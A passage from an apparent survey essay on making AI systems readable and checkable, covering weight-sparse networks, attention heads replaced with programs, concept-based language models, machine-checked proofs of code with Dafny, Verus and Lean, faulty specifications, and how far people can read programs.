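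The training method also wastes compute. Many neurons stop responding to anything, and the researchers doubt that their procedure explores the possible patterns of connections efficiently. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of how much a better method could save. They replaced each weight matrix W in GPT-2 Small, a dense model that was already trained, with a product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. Each unit between A and B reads from a few channels and writes to a few others.

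Replacing all 48 matrices in the model's layers gave a loss of 3.90, because the small errors in each matrix accumulated. Adjusting the remaining nonzero weights brought the loss down to 3.44. A model with the same number of nonzero weights, trained from scratch with the method of Gao and colleagues, reached 3.45. It was trained on 2.9 billion tokens, about 140 times the 20.6 million that Yan and colleagues used.

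This suggests that finding a good sparse network takes a lot of training mainly when the training starts from scratch. However, the comparison leaves out the tokens used to train GPT-2 originally, and about a third of the weights were nonzero, far more than 1 in 1,000. It also covers only the resources used in training. Yan and colleagues tested larger models too, up to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, but replaced only one matrix in each, so errors could not accumulate across layers.

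### Wider networks and the limit on size

Setting more weights to zero at a fixed width makes circuits smaller but makes the model worse at predicting text. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes circuits smaller and improves prediction. A wider network has more ways to arrange the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer of them.

But a more capable model eventually needs more nonzero weights as well, and Gao and colleagues could not keep their models readable beyond tens of millions of such weights. More training data improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger. Extra width also wastes computation on current hardware, because the processor still multiplies the added weights, most of which are zeros. Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020, but consider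 it infeasible to train frontier models this way.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters as a remaining challenge.

It is also unclear how much of a sparse network people can read at the sizes where the method works. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this by setting one weight at a time to zero and recording where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions to describe those places, for example "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a word".

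To score a function, the researchers switched the weight back on only where the function applied. The function counts as a good description if this restores at least 75% of the lost performance and switching the weight on everywhere else restores at most 25%. It also can't apply to more than half of the text, which rules out descriptions that are true almost everywhere. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights with a good description. The last column counts only weights whose descriptions worked reliably across ten new pieces of text.

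| Model | Original text | One new text | Ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same design and learned from the same stories. By the strictest test, the share of explainable weights is more than six times as large in the sparse model as in the other. Among the weights that matter most, the share is higher still, at roughly a quarter in the sparse models. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each model failed the test. Even a successful description covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation.

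### Limiting the active neurons instead

A milder constraint leaves the weights dense and limits how many neurons can be active at once. One early attempt used an activation function called SoLU, in which strong neuron responses suppress weaker ones. Barez and colleagues describe how the weaker responses still carried a mixture of concepts, and how a later rescaling step undid the suppression by making them strong again.

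A strict limit prevents this. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 small models on children's stories. In most of them, only the K most active neurons in each layer could pass on a value, and all the others went to exactly zero. They found that the loss L followed

L ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

where M is the number of neurons in a layer divided by the number of channels. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times wider brings it back down.

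The researchers then studied a model with 8 active neurons out of 8,192 in each layer. A language model described what each neuron responds to, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would respond to new examples. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

The dense model needed only an eighth as many neurons. Including attention weights, the readable model has five to six times as many weights per layer. This is far less than 100 to 1,000 times, but the result is also less readable. Each neuron has a clear meaning, but it still reads from and writes to every channel, so the connections between neurons remain hard to follow. The formula comes from tiny models trained on very simple text and may not hold for large ones.

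### Replacing attention heads with programs

Dense models need much less compute than sparse ones, so it would be useful to make existing dense models readable after training. Gao and colleagues took a first step by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with simple mathematical maps to translate between them. When they changed the channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type.

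In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) replace parts of a trained model with Python programs. They record how an attention head divides its attention among earlier tokens, show a summary to a language model, and ask it for a program that produces the same pattern from the text alone. One program might attend to the first token, and another to the subject of the sentence. Generating the programs for four models cost about $150.

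The researchers measure fit by intersection over union. For each pair of tokens, they compare the head's attention with the program's, then divide the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the first token and 20% to the previous one, while the program gives 60% and 40%. The fit is (0.6 + 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%, although 80% of the program's attention matches the head's.

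For each head, Hayes and colleagues chose the best program in the whole collection, usually one written for a different head. The average fit was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and 79% for Llama-3B. By the same arithmetic, a fit of 79% means the program and the head agree on the placement of about 88% of the attention. Hayes and colleagues suggest that heads in larger models are more specialised and so easier to describe. The three models also differ in design and training, so size may not be the only reason.

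They then replaced heads in the models with programs, starting with the heads the programs matched best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by 16% in the best case. Accuracy on six sets of multiple-choice questions barely changed until they had replaced 30–40% of the heads.

These results look better than they are, because some of the replaced heads did very little. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text, apparently as a way of doing nothing. A program can easily copy such heads, so they tend to be among the first replaced. To check for this, Hayes and colleagues also deleted the same heads without replacing them.

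| Model | Perplexity | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Programs better at every level tested | No clear difference until about half the heads are gone |
| TinyLlama | No clear difference until about a quarter are gone | No clear difference until about a third are gone |
| Llama-3B | Programs better at every level tested | Programs better |

Replacing a quarter of TinyLlama's heads with programs preserved hardly anything that deleting them would have lost. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence that the programs do some of the heads' work, as is a test in which the researchers gave heads the wrong kind of program. In that test, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads, so a program has to be roughly right to be better than nothing. A stricter test would start with the heads whose deletion does the most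 harm and measure how much of that harm the programs undo.

Even a perfect set of programs would leave most of the model opaque. A program determines which tokens a head attends to, but the original weights still determine what the head copies from them, and the neurons are unchanged. Barez and colleagues describe a related method that fine-tunes a trained model until each head attends to only a few tokens. The fine-tuned model performs about as well as the original, which suggests that much of the attention in ordinary models is unnecessary.

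### Language models built from readable concepts

The largest models with a readability constraint come from the company Guide Labs. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, December 2025) announced that the company had built such a model "without sacrificing performance". The company released the model in February 2026, and *Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) describes its performance more cautiously as "within range" of models trained on 2 to 7 times as much data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) gives the full measurements.

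Steerling-8B has an ordinary transformer body, followed by a concept module just before the output. The module expresses the body's result as a sum of concepts, such as "Mediterranean cuisine" or "formal tone". The score of each possible next token is then

score = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual.

The known concepts come from a list of more than 33,000, which Guide Labs used to label over a trillion tokens of training text. The model learns the unknown concepts itself, and the residual is whatever the concepts miss. Because the score is a sum, a reader can see exactly how much each concept contributed to a word, but not how the body computed which concepts were present. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the whole model is understandable.

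This restriction is much looser than setting weights to zero, which probably explains why it reduces capability so little. Anything the named concepts can't express can still pass through the unknown concepts or the residual. In Steerling-8B, the known and unknown concepts together account for about 88% of the score by magnitude. A known concept can also carry more information than its name suggests, as in Madsen and colleagues' example of a "sports" concept that contains hidden information about gender.

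To measure the module's effect on performance, they trained models with and without it over a thousandfold range of compute. They used ordinary models, which predict the next token, and diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens. They conclude that the module reduces performance by a small amount that doesn't change with scale. The table shows how the loss changes with compute C, along with the estimated floor it would approach with unlimited data and parameters. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

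| Model | Loss falls as | Estimated floor |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | C^(−0.060) | 1.86 (1.52–1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | C^(−0.070) | 1.19 (0.49–1.59) |
| Diffusion | C^(−0.053) | 2.66 (1.95–2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | C^(−0.072) | 1.94 (0.14–2.47) |

In the table, the loss falls faster and to a lower floor with the concept module. The faster fall probably comes from an artificial disadvantage for the smallest models, as Madsen and colleagues explain, rather than from a benefit of the module at large scale. The list of concepts is the same size for every model, so it makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model of 10 million, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This makes the improvement with scale look steeper. The results are therefore good evidence against a penalty that grows over this range, but not a reliable estimate of the long-run difference.

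Even a small difference in loss can take substantial compute to offset. If loss falls with compute C as C^(−0.060), a model with 1% higher loss needs about 18% more compute to match the better model, and one with 5% higher loss needs more than twice the compute. These figures exclude the work of labelling a trillion tokens.

Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the benchmark average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The gap may come entirely from the differences in compute and training data, not from the concept module. Training a second model of the same size on the same tokens, without the module, would show how much of the gap the module causes.

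## What it costs to require proof that a program is correct

A program or a sparse network can be easy to follow and still be wrong. For more assurance, a designer can require a proof of correctness with every program. The system then has to produce the program, a specification of exactly what the program must do, and a proof that it does so. In spring 2026 the best models could rarely produce all three. By autumn, proofs for short programs cost about a dollar each, and the specification had become the harder part.

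### Tests, solvers and proof assistants

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A loop adds the whole numbers from 0 to n, and the specification requires the result s to equal n(n + 1)/2 for every n ≥ 0. Tests can check this only for particular values of n, such as n = 10, where s should be 55.

Dafny covers every n by passing the question to an automated solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. Because the loop can run any number of times, the programmer has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that stays true after every pass. Here it is s = i(i + 1)/2, where i counts the passes. The solver then has three short things to check:

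- At the start, i and s are both 0, so the invariant holds.
- Each pass adds i + 1 to s, and i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, so it still holds.
- At the end i = n, so s = n(n + 1)/2, as the specification requires.

Verus does the same job for programs in Rust, a mainstream language. Lean, a proof assistant, instead needs a complete proof, and its core program, the kernel, checks every step. Solvers are faster, but *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) points out that solvers offer no recourse when they run out of time. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone can re-check a Lean proof from the file alone, whereas nobody can re-check a pass from Verus outside Verus.

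### Learning from failing inputs

A solver can also guide the search for a program. In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, one component proposes a program and another looks for an input that makes the program fail. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) traces the method to "sketches", partial programs whose gaps a synthesizer fills.

*Synthesizing Loop-Free Programs with Rust and Z3* (Fitzgerald, 2020) uses the task of taking a binary number and returning one whose only 1 is in the position of the input's rightmost 0. For example, 0011 becomes 0100. Suppose the numbers have four digits and an input with no 0 should give 0000. A run might go as follows.

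| Round | Examples so far | Proposed program | Failing input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 → 0001 | x + 1 | 0010 (gives 0011, should give 0001) |
| 2 | Also 0010 → 0001 | Always 0001 | 0001 (gives 0001, should give 0010) |
| 3 | Also 0001 → 0010 | (not x) and (x + 1) | None |

In the last program, "not" flips every digit, and "and" keeps a 1 only where both numbers have a 1. For 0001, the program combines 1110 with 0010 to give 0010.

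Each failing input rules out the current program and every other program with the same fault, so three examples were enough here. The last step is the proof, which *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes as asking the solver for any input on which the program breaks the specification. If the solver shows that there is none, the program is correct for all inputs. A computer could try all 16 four-digit binary inputs, but the same check also works for 64-digit inputs, of which there are about 18 billion billion. In an example from *Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* (2020), the solver confirms a proposed function, x², for every real number.

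Fitzgerald's synthesizer solved the rightmost-0 task in under a second and found the shortest solution in about a minute, but it had found nothing on some harder tasks when Fitzgerald gave up waiting. According to *Sciduction* (2012), the loop works well when checking a program is much easier than finding one. It works badly when each check is slow or nobody has a precise specification. WorldCoder repairs its game simulators in the same kind of loop, but it checks them against the record of play instead of using a solver, so it can find errors but can't prove that none remain.

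### The same models with and without proof

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest measurement in *VeriContest*. They collected 1,006 programming-contest problems, each with a specification, a Rust program and a Verus proof, and tested ten models on each part separately. The table shows how often four of the models succeeded in a single attempt.

| Model | Code that passes tests | Specification | Proof, given the other two | All three |
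|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 57.2% | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 27.2% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 22.6% | 12.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 82.5% | 0.4% | 4.6% | 0.2% |

Requiring a specification and a proof therefore lowered GPT-5.5's score by about 91 points. A verified program is also about six times as long as the code alone, because the average problem has 37 lines of code, 32 of specification and 158 of proof.

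A single attempt is a harsh test because the model can't use the verifier's error messages to fix a failed proof. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 proved 48.5% with up to ten rounds of repair, but 20.5% with ten independent attempts. Breen and colleagues found a similar gain on 250 contest problems, where the model was given a Dafny specification and had to write both the program and the proof. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% in one attempt, while their system, which allowed 20 rounds of feedback, solved 56.4%.

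Serbanuta and colleagues then gave the VeriContest specifications and programs, translated into Lean, to Claude Opus 5.5. It proved all 1,325 theorems for the 1,007 problems then in the collection. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The whole run cost $1,792, or $1.78 per problem and about five cents per line of code. In a second run, the cheaper GPT-6 Luna tried each theorem first, and Opus tried only those Luna failed to prove. This run cost about a third as much.

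These researchers make the Lean-based verifier they were testing, and their agents had tools and worked examples that GPT-5.5 lacked. But they also ran Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task with only a plain model call and up to ten rounds. The next table lists that result alongside other comparisons between older and newer models.

| Task | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Completing Dafny proofs | Claude Opus 3: 68% | Claude Opus 4.1: 89% |
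| Verus proofs, ten rounds | GPT-5.5: 48.5% of a representative sample | Claude Opus 5.5: 98% of the 50 with the longest known proofs |
| Sample of ten Lean theorems | Claude Haiku 4.5: none in 43 attempts | Claude Haiku 5.5, medium effort: all ten |

The first row comes from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which reports progress from 68% to 96% over about a year. The 96% counts every task that at least one of several models solved, so 89% is the fairer comparison. In the second row, Opus 5.5 may have seen the published Verus proofs in training. No Lean proofs of these theorems existed before the experiment, so the Lean results are less likely to come from memory.

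Other benchmarks are also becoming too easy. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that agents without special tools solved 93 to 100 of 100 Lean verification tasks drawn from a 500-task benchmark. The harness still made a large difference, as one version of the paper's own system solved 100 tasks and another solved 67 with the same model at the same effort. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) introduces a generator of harder tasks because its system could already solve the existing ones.

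### Correct but too slow

A system can make its proofs easier by writing a less efficient program. Breen and colleagues translated their verified Dafny programs into Python and ran them on the original contest tests. Only 38 of 127 verified programs for easy and medium problems passed. Of the other 89, 83 ran out of time, 6 ran out of memory, and none failed because of a wrong answer.

Part of the delay came from translation, since Dafny's sets and maps run slowly in Python. The rest came from specifications that defined the correct answer but set no limit on running time. A simple program that tries every possibility is often the easiest to prove correct. *P³* (2026) likewise reports that agents met formal specifications with programs whose running time grows exponentially.

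This loss of speed is largely avoidable. The VeriContest programs had already met the contest sites' time limits when Opus 5.5 proved them all correct without changing the code. Proving a fast program correct takes more work than choosing whichever program is easiest to prove, but that work now requires few resources. A designer could also write the specification to limit how many steps the program takes.

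### Too few examples to learn from

Models have been trained on far less verified code than ordinary code. On GitHub, a code-sharing site, Breen and colleagues found about 400 million Python files and 120,000 files in Dafny, a language for writing verified programs. Python files outnumbered Dafny files by more than 3,000 to one.

The effect appears even in ordinary programming. When Xie and colleagues replaced the English problem description with a formal specification, GPT-5.5's success rate at writing code fell from 97.5% to 77.4%. Models often copied types that exist only in Verus specifications into code that had to run. Success also depends on the verifier. In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues found that 82% of tasks in Dafny could be solved by at least one of nine models, compared with 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, though the three sets of tasks weren't identical despite heavy overlap.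 The researchers suggest that models did worse in Verus partly because it is newer, and in Lean because they had learned it mainly from mathematics.

In *Formal Disco*, Poesia, Henniger and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the shortage of examples by having models write them. Harvard's Kempner Institute (2026), announcing the work in November, reported a total of more than 100,000 verified programs in Dafny, Verus and Frama-C, a verifier for C.

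Three kinds of worker, each a language model with its own instructions, share a list of tasks:

- An initiator reads the introduction to a random GitHub project, along with up to two excerpts from the language's manual, and writes a small verified program on a related theme.
- A fixer takes a program that the verifier rejected, reads the error messages and tries to repair it, with at most three attempts.
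- An extender takes a program that works and adds something, such as a new function or a lemma (a helper theorem).

The verifier checks every result, so nobody has to grade the programs by hand. But a model trained only on its successes might learn to write the same easy program again and again. To prevent this, Poesia and colleagues measure variety by entropy. For a feature such as the number of loops, let p(v) be the share of programs with the value v. The entropy is

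H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v).

The entropy is 0 if no program has a loop, and 2 bits if equal numbers of programs have zero, one, two and three loops. After each run, the successful programs are ranked by how rare their features are, such as the size of the lemmas and the arrangement of the loops, and the next version of the model trains on the top third.

Claude models wrote the first batch. Qwen 2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, then learned from that batch and from its own later output. After five rounds it matched or beat the Claude models at all three tasks, and its programs were more varied on nearly every feature measured.

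Without the project introductions, the share of attempts that gave a verified program fell from 23% to 13%, and the programs repeatedly covered textbook subjects such as stacks and search trees. Dividing the work among three workers also helped. Their programs averaged 268 lines and once exceeded 3,000, while a single worker writing whole programs never got past 128.

To test the data, Poesia and colleagues trained the same Qwen model to fill gaps in programs it hadn't seen, nearly all of them written by people. The annotations in the table are statements, such as loop invariants, that help the solver.

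| Task | Qwen before | Qwen after | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verus annotations, one attempt | 8.7% | 43.0% | 43% |
| Dafny annotations, 16 attempts | 19.5% | 40.4% | 41.4% in one attempt |
| Dafny lemmas, one attempt | 4.5% | 25.5% | 61.6% |

In two of the three tests, success rose about fivefold without changing the model's size or design, so much of its earlier weakness came from a lack of examples. The lemma result suggests that this wasn't the only problem, although Claude could reason before answering and the trained Qwen model could not. The data is also limited because the verifier checks that each program meets its specification without checking whether the specification is worthwhile.

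### When the specification is wrong

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem using a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result not be negative, a program that always returns 0 meets it. The verifier will rightly accept the proof, even though the correct answer for 5, 3 and 7 is 7.

A specification can also be missing. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to repeat a published method for writing Dafny programs on a set of simple tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those stated no condition that the result had to meet. For these programs, Dafny checked things like whether every loop ends but proved nothing general about the answers. In the researchers' own system, where every proof must refer to a separate specification, 11% of the verified programs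 failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 15% on another.

Several groups have measured how often specifications are faulty.

| Specifications | How the faults came to light | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVER, 161 written by people | Audit by AI agents | 50% |
| VeriContest, 1,006 reviewed by experts | Tests with wrong outputs, and review | 6% |
| 250 Dafny contest problems | Review by a language model | 6% |
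| Tasks solved in *A benchmark for vericoding* | People read a sample | 9% too weak, 15% badly translated |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.8 for real software | Adversarial audit | 44% |

The first row comes from Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all the findings. The audit also makes requiring proof appear less limiting, because much of what had looked like a failure to prove things was a fault in the benchmark. In CLEVER's original tests, models completed only 1 of its 161 tasks from start to finish, while newer agents completed as many as 59. Where the benchmark's own materials were sound, the best agent succeeded on 96%, although the agents themselves judged whether their specifications were valid.

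Specifications can be tested much like programs. Xie and colleagues converted most of the specifications in their collection into code and ran it on deliberately wrong answers. One specification, for finding the first and last positions of a number in a list, accepted −9 and −8 as positions. Faults like this had got through even though two experts normally review each problem.

*Re:Form* (2025) examined 115 failures in Dafny and found that 52% involved specifications that were too weak and under 4% involved trivial ones, which suggests that models don't write poor specifications mainly to cheat.

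Ma and colleagues tested how much a good specification helps in repairing 500 real faults in existing software. About a quarter of the repairs that passed every test were still wrong for some input. Giving Claude Opus 4.8 a correct formal specification raised the share of faults it fixed from 85% to 95%. When it wrote the specification itself, it did no better than without one. Those specifications typically covered only part of the required behaviour.

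So requiring proof can improve a system's work, provided someone supplies the right specification. Ma and colleagues also note that nothing can formally guarantee that a specification matches what a person meant in ordinary language. Stronger models may write better specifications, but somebody still has to judge whether they match the intention.

### Tasks that nobody can fully specify

Nobody knows how to write a full specification for image recognition. For a cat detector, it would be a formula over pixel values that is true for every picture of a cat and false for every other picture. Anyone who wrote that formula would already have a cat detector, because a computer could evaluate it directly. A million labelled photographs don't solve the problem, because they don't specify the correct answer for a new photograph.

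Researchers can still prove partial properties of image classifiers. A common one is robustness, which means that if a network labels a particular picture "cat", it gives the same label to every picture that differs from it by less than a fixed amount per pixel. Robustness helps protect against tampering, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct, since a network that labels everything "cat" is perfectly robust. The proofs about aircraft collision-avoidance networks were also partial, since they showed that the advice stayed within stated bounds but not that it was the best advice.

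Translation, medical advice and conversation, like image recognition, have no full specification of a correct answer. Chess does, because the rules define the result of perfect play from any position, but checking a move against that specification would usually take an impossibly long search. A designer who insisted on a full proof of correctness therefore couldn't build a system for any of these tasks. A stronger prover would help in some chess positions, but it wouldn't help with tasks that lack a specification, such as recognizing a cat.

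### Mathematics checked by machine

Mathematics is at the other extreme, because a theorem's statement is its specification. Formal proof has quickly become easier there. Bursuc and colleagues report that the best score on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 50% in mid-2024 to 99.6% in August 2025.

Machine checking can also prevent mistakes like the one in an early attempt to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than a classical computer needs. Aaronson welcomed a proof by Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein in his post *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, but they retracted it after another mathematician found an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma. Lean would not have accepted a proof that depended on a false lemma.

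Lean can also accept a proof before anyone understands it, because it only checks whether each step follows from the ones before. In the VeriContest run, it accepted an average of 38 new proofs an hour, faster than anyone could have studied them. People can therefore rely on a result before they understand the proof, as long as they have checked that the formal statement means what they think it means.

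How much reading a proof saves depends on the length of the statement it proves. A famous conjecture may take a few lines to state and hundreds of pages to prove. The median VeriContest problem has 26 lines of specification for 33 lines of code, so reading the specification instead of the program saves only about a fifth of the lines. Proof saves the most reading when a short specification describes a long program, such as a sorting routine rewritten for speed.

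## Limits on how much people can read

When a program has no short specification, someone has to read the program to check it, and it may be too long to read even if the language is legible. A Python programmer can follow any line of the LeaPR chess models, but some of those models are 50,000 lines long. At 100 lines an hour, checking a model of that length would take one person more than twelve working weeks.

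### A reading budget

Suppose a reviewer can check at most L lines. The hypothesis space then shrinks to H_L, the set of programs with no more than L lines, and the loss of accuracy is

cost(L) = R*(H_L) − R*(H),

where R* is the lowest risk of any program in a space and H contains programs of every length. Raising L adds programs and removes none, so the cost can only fall or stay the same.

The following invented figures describe a task on which the best program of any length errs on 3% of cases.

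| Lines the reviewer can check | Reading time at 100 lines an hour | Error of the best program | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | 20% | 17 |
| 100 | 1 hour | 8% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 hours | 4% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 hours | 3% | 0 |

Going from 100 lines to 1,000 takes nine more hours of reading and adds 4 percentage points of accuracy. The last point takes another 90 hours. A stronger synthesizer is more likely to find the best 100-line program, but that program will still be wrong in 8% of cases, so better search can't recover the accuracy lost by limiting the program's length.

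A shared library can reduce the accuracy lost to a limit on reading. Suppose a reviewer has 100 programs to check and time to read 10,000 lines, or 100 lines per program. If 2,000 of those lines are a library that all the programs use, 80 lines remain for each program. Suppose also that 80 lines that call the library can do the work of 400 ordinary lines, and that the best 400-line program errs on 5% of cases. The accuracy lost to the reading limit then falls from 5 percentage points to 2, with no extra reading. This works only if the reviewer can remember what the library's functions do.

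### Testing whether people understand a program

The budget treats all lines as equally hard to read, but some are harder than others. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, in *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, point out that earlier work on programmatic policies usually just printed a program and called it interpretable. To check, they had 33 people read programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and handles markers, and another 60 read programs for MicroRTS, a small strategy game. Each person rated a program's readability from 1 to 5, then picked the video that showed what it did.

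The table gives the results for Karel. All five programs use the same small language, which was originally designed for teaching beginners.

| Program | Average rating | Picked the right video | LINT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 4.25 | 75% | 0.93 |
| Maze | 4.03 | 69% | 0.63 |
| TopOff | 3.09 | 31% | 0.05 |
| FourCorners | 2.94 | 56% | 0.01 |
| Seeder | 2.53 | 66% | 0.02 |

People could follow some of these programs much better than others, so the language alone didn't determine how understandable a program was. People can also find a program readable without understanding it well. In MicroRTS, they gave two programs an average of 3.9 out of 5 for readability but picked the right video only 56% and 59% of the time. The videos are an imperfect test, since some participants said they could easily rule out wrong answers for Seeder.

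The last column, the LINT score, is an attempt to measure readability without recruiting human readers. One copy of GPT-4 reads the program and describes its behaviour in plain English, without programming terms or line-by-line instructions. A second copy checks that the description follows those rules. A third copy, which is given only the description and the rules of the programming language, writes a new program from it. The score is the share of situations in which the old and new programs choose the same action. The ban on instructions matters because the first copy could otherwise list the weights of a neural network, and the third could rebuild the network perfectly without anyone having understood it.

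To validate the score, the researchers added useless code that made programs harder to read without changing what they did. The average score fell from 0.72 to 0.58 in MicroRTS and from 0.33 to 0.09 in Karel. An earlier version of the work, *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023), compared ordinary C programs with winning entries from a contest for unreadable code, and the unreadable ones also scored lower.

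LINT scores agreed less closely with people's judgments. Their correlation with readability ratings was 0.45 for Karel and 0.28 for MicroRTS, and with choosing the right video it was only 0.20 and 0.13. Still, the alternatives did worse. GPT-4's direct ratings of the programs were almost unrelated to people's ratings in Karel, and counting lines or loops was unreliable. LINT can therefore flag a large difference in readability, but it isn't precise enough to enforce a minimum standard. It also depends on the language model's knowledge, which may be more or less than the intended reader's. Bashir and colleagues warn against training a system to maximise LINT scores, because the system might learn to encode the program in the description.

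Letting people read what a search has tried can also help it find a program. In *Interpretable Program Synthesis*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) asked 18 people to guide a synthesizer that writes text patterns, such as one that accepts "1,2,3" but rejects "1,". An ordinary version showed only finished programs that fitted every example. Another version also showed what the synthesizer had tried, and let people rule out or favour whole branches of the search. On the two hard tasks, none of the twelve attempts with the ordinary version succeeded, compared with five of twelve with the other version.

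The study was small, but it suggests that a partly legible search can solve tasks that a hidden one can't. The synthesizer could try more than 20,000 programs in 20 seconds, and a person spending a minute on each would need over 300 hours to read them. The way programs were displayed also mattered. Participants found a list of sample programs the most overwhelming display, and most preferred a tree that grouped programs by structure and let them dismiss thousands at once.

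### Networks with a few hundred numbers

People can also fail to understand a program or network that is very small. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes a collection of tiny neural networks from the Alignment Research Center, which is unconnected with the ARC puzzles. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that the researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They have not fully understood another with 432, despite substantial effort.

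Their strict standard requires an explanation to predict how often the network is right by reasoning from its weights. For the 432-parameter network, they would call it a major breakthrough if such a prediction were as precise as an estimate from running the network on random lists with the same amount of computation. A person checking a rule for a particular use might accept a lower standard.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand, because the parts interact. The 432-parameter network would fit on a single page, but it has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers one at a time. Each neuron is either on or off after each number, so there are up to 2¹⁶˙¹⁰ = 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, on-off patterns. The 32-parameter network has 4 neurons and reads three numbers, so it has at most 2¹² = 4,096 patterns. Checking every pattern is feasible for the small network but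 not for the large one.

The researchers can read some pieces of the network. One pair of neurons, A and B, keeps track of the largest number so far, which is the sum A + B. Both start at zero. When a new number x arrives, A becomes the old sum, s, and B becomes x − s, or zero if that is negative. The new sum is s + max(0, x − s), which is the larger of s and x. After the numbers 3, 5 and 2, for example, A is 5 and B is 0. The trained weights follow this pattern only approximately, and the researchers have not managed to combine such pieces into an adequate prediction of the whole network's accuracy.

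They did use the idea to build a network by hand. This network, which people can understand, is larger than the trained one, with 22 neurons (726 parameters in the same layout), and is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3%. Its designers gave every neuron a function they could describe, whereas training keeps any arrangement of weights that works. A Python programmer could do the same task in a line or two by sorting the list. A limit on length excludes programs that are too long to read, but not short, tangled ones.

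### How much work the names do

People tend to find programs and diagrams clearer than networks partly because their parts have names. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued this more sharply in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*.

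Wentworth uses a diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. Replacing every label with a random string wouldn't change the model's predictions, but a reader would no longer know what the model was about. For Wentworth, interpretability means matching the parts of a model to things in the world, and a label doesn't show that the match is real. Someone who finds a node called "tree" still has to test whether it responds to trees, just as they would with a neuron. Wentworth later extended the argument to large programs written by people, where variables often drift away from what their names suggest. LeaPR's chess function had the same fault. It was described as measuring pressure near the king, but its code counted only checks.

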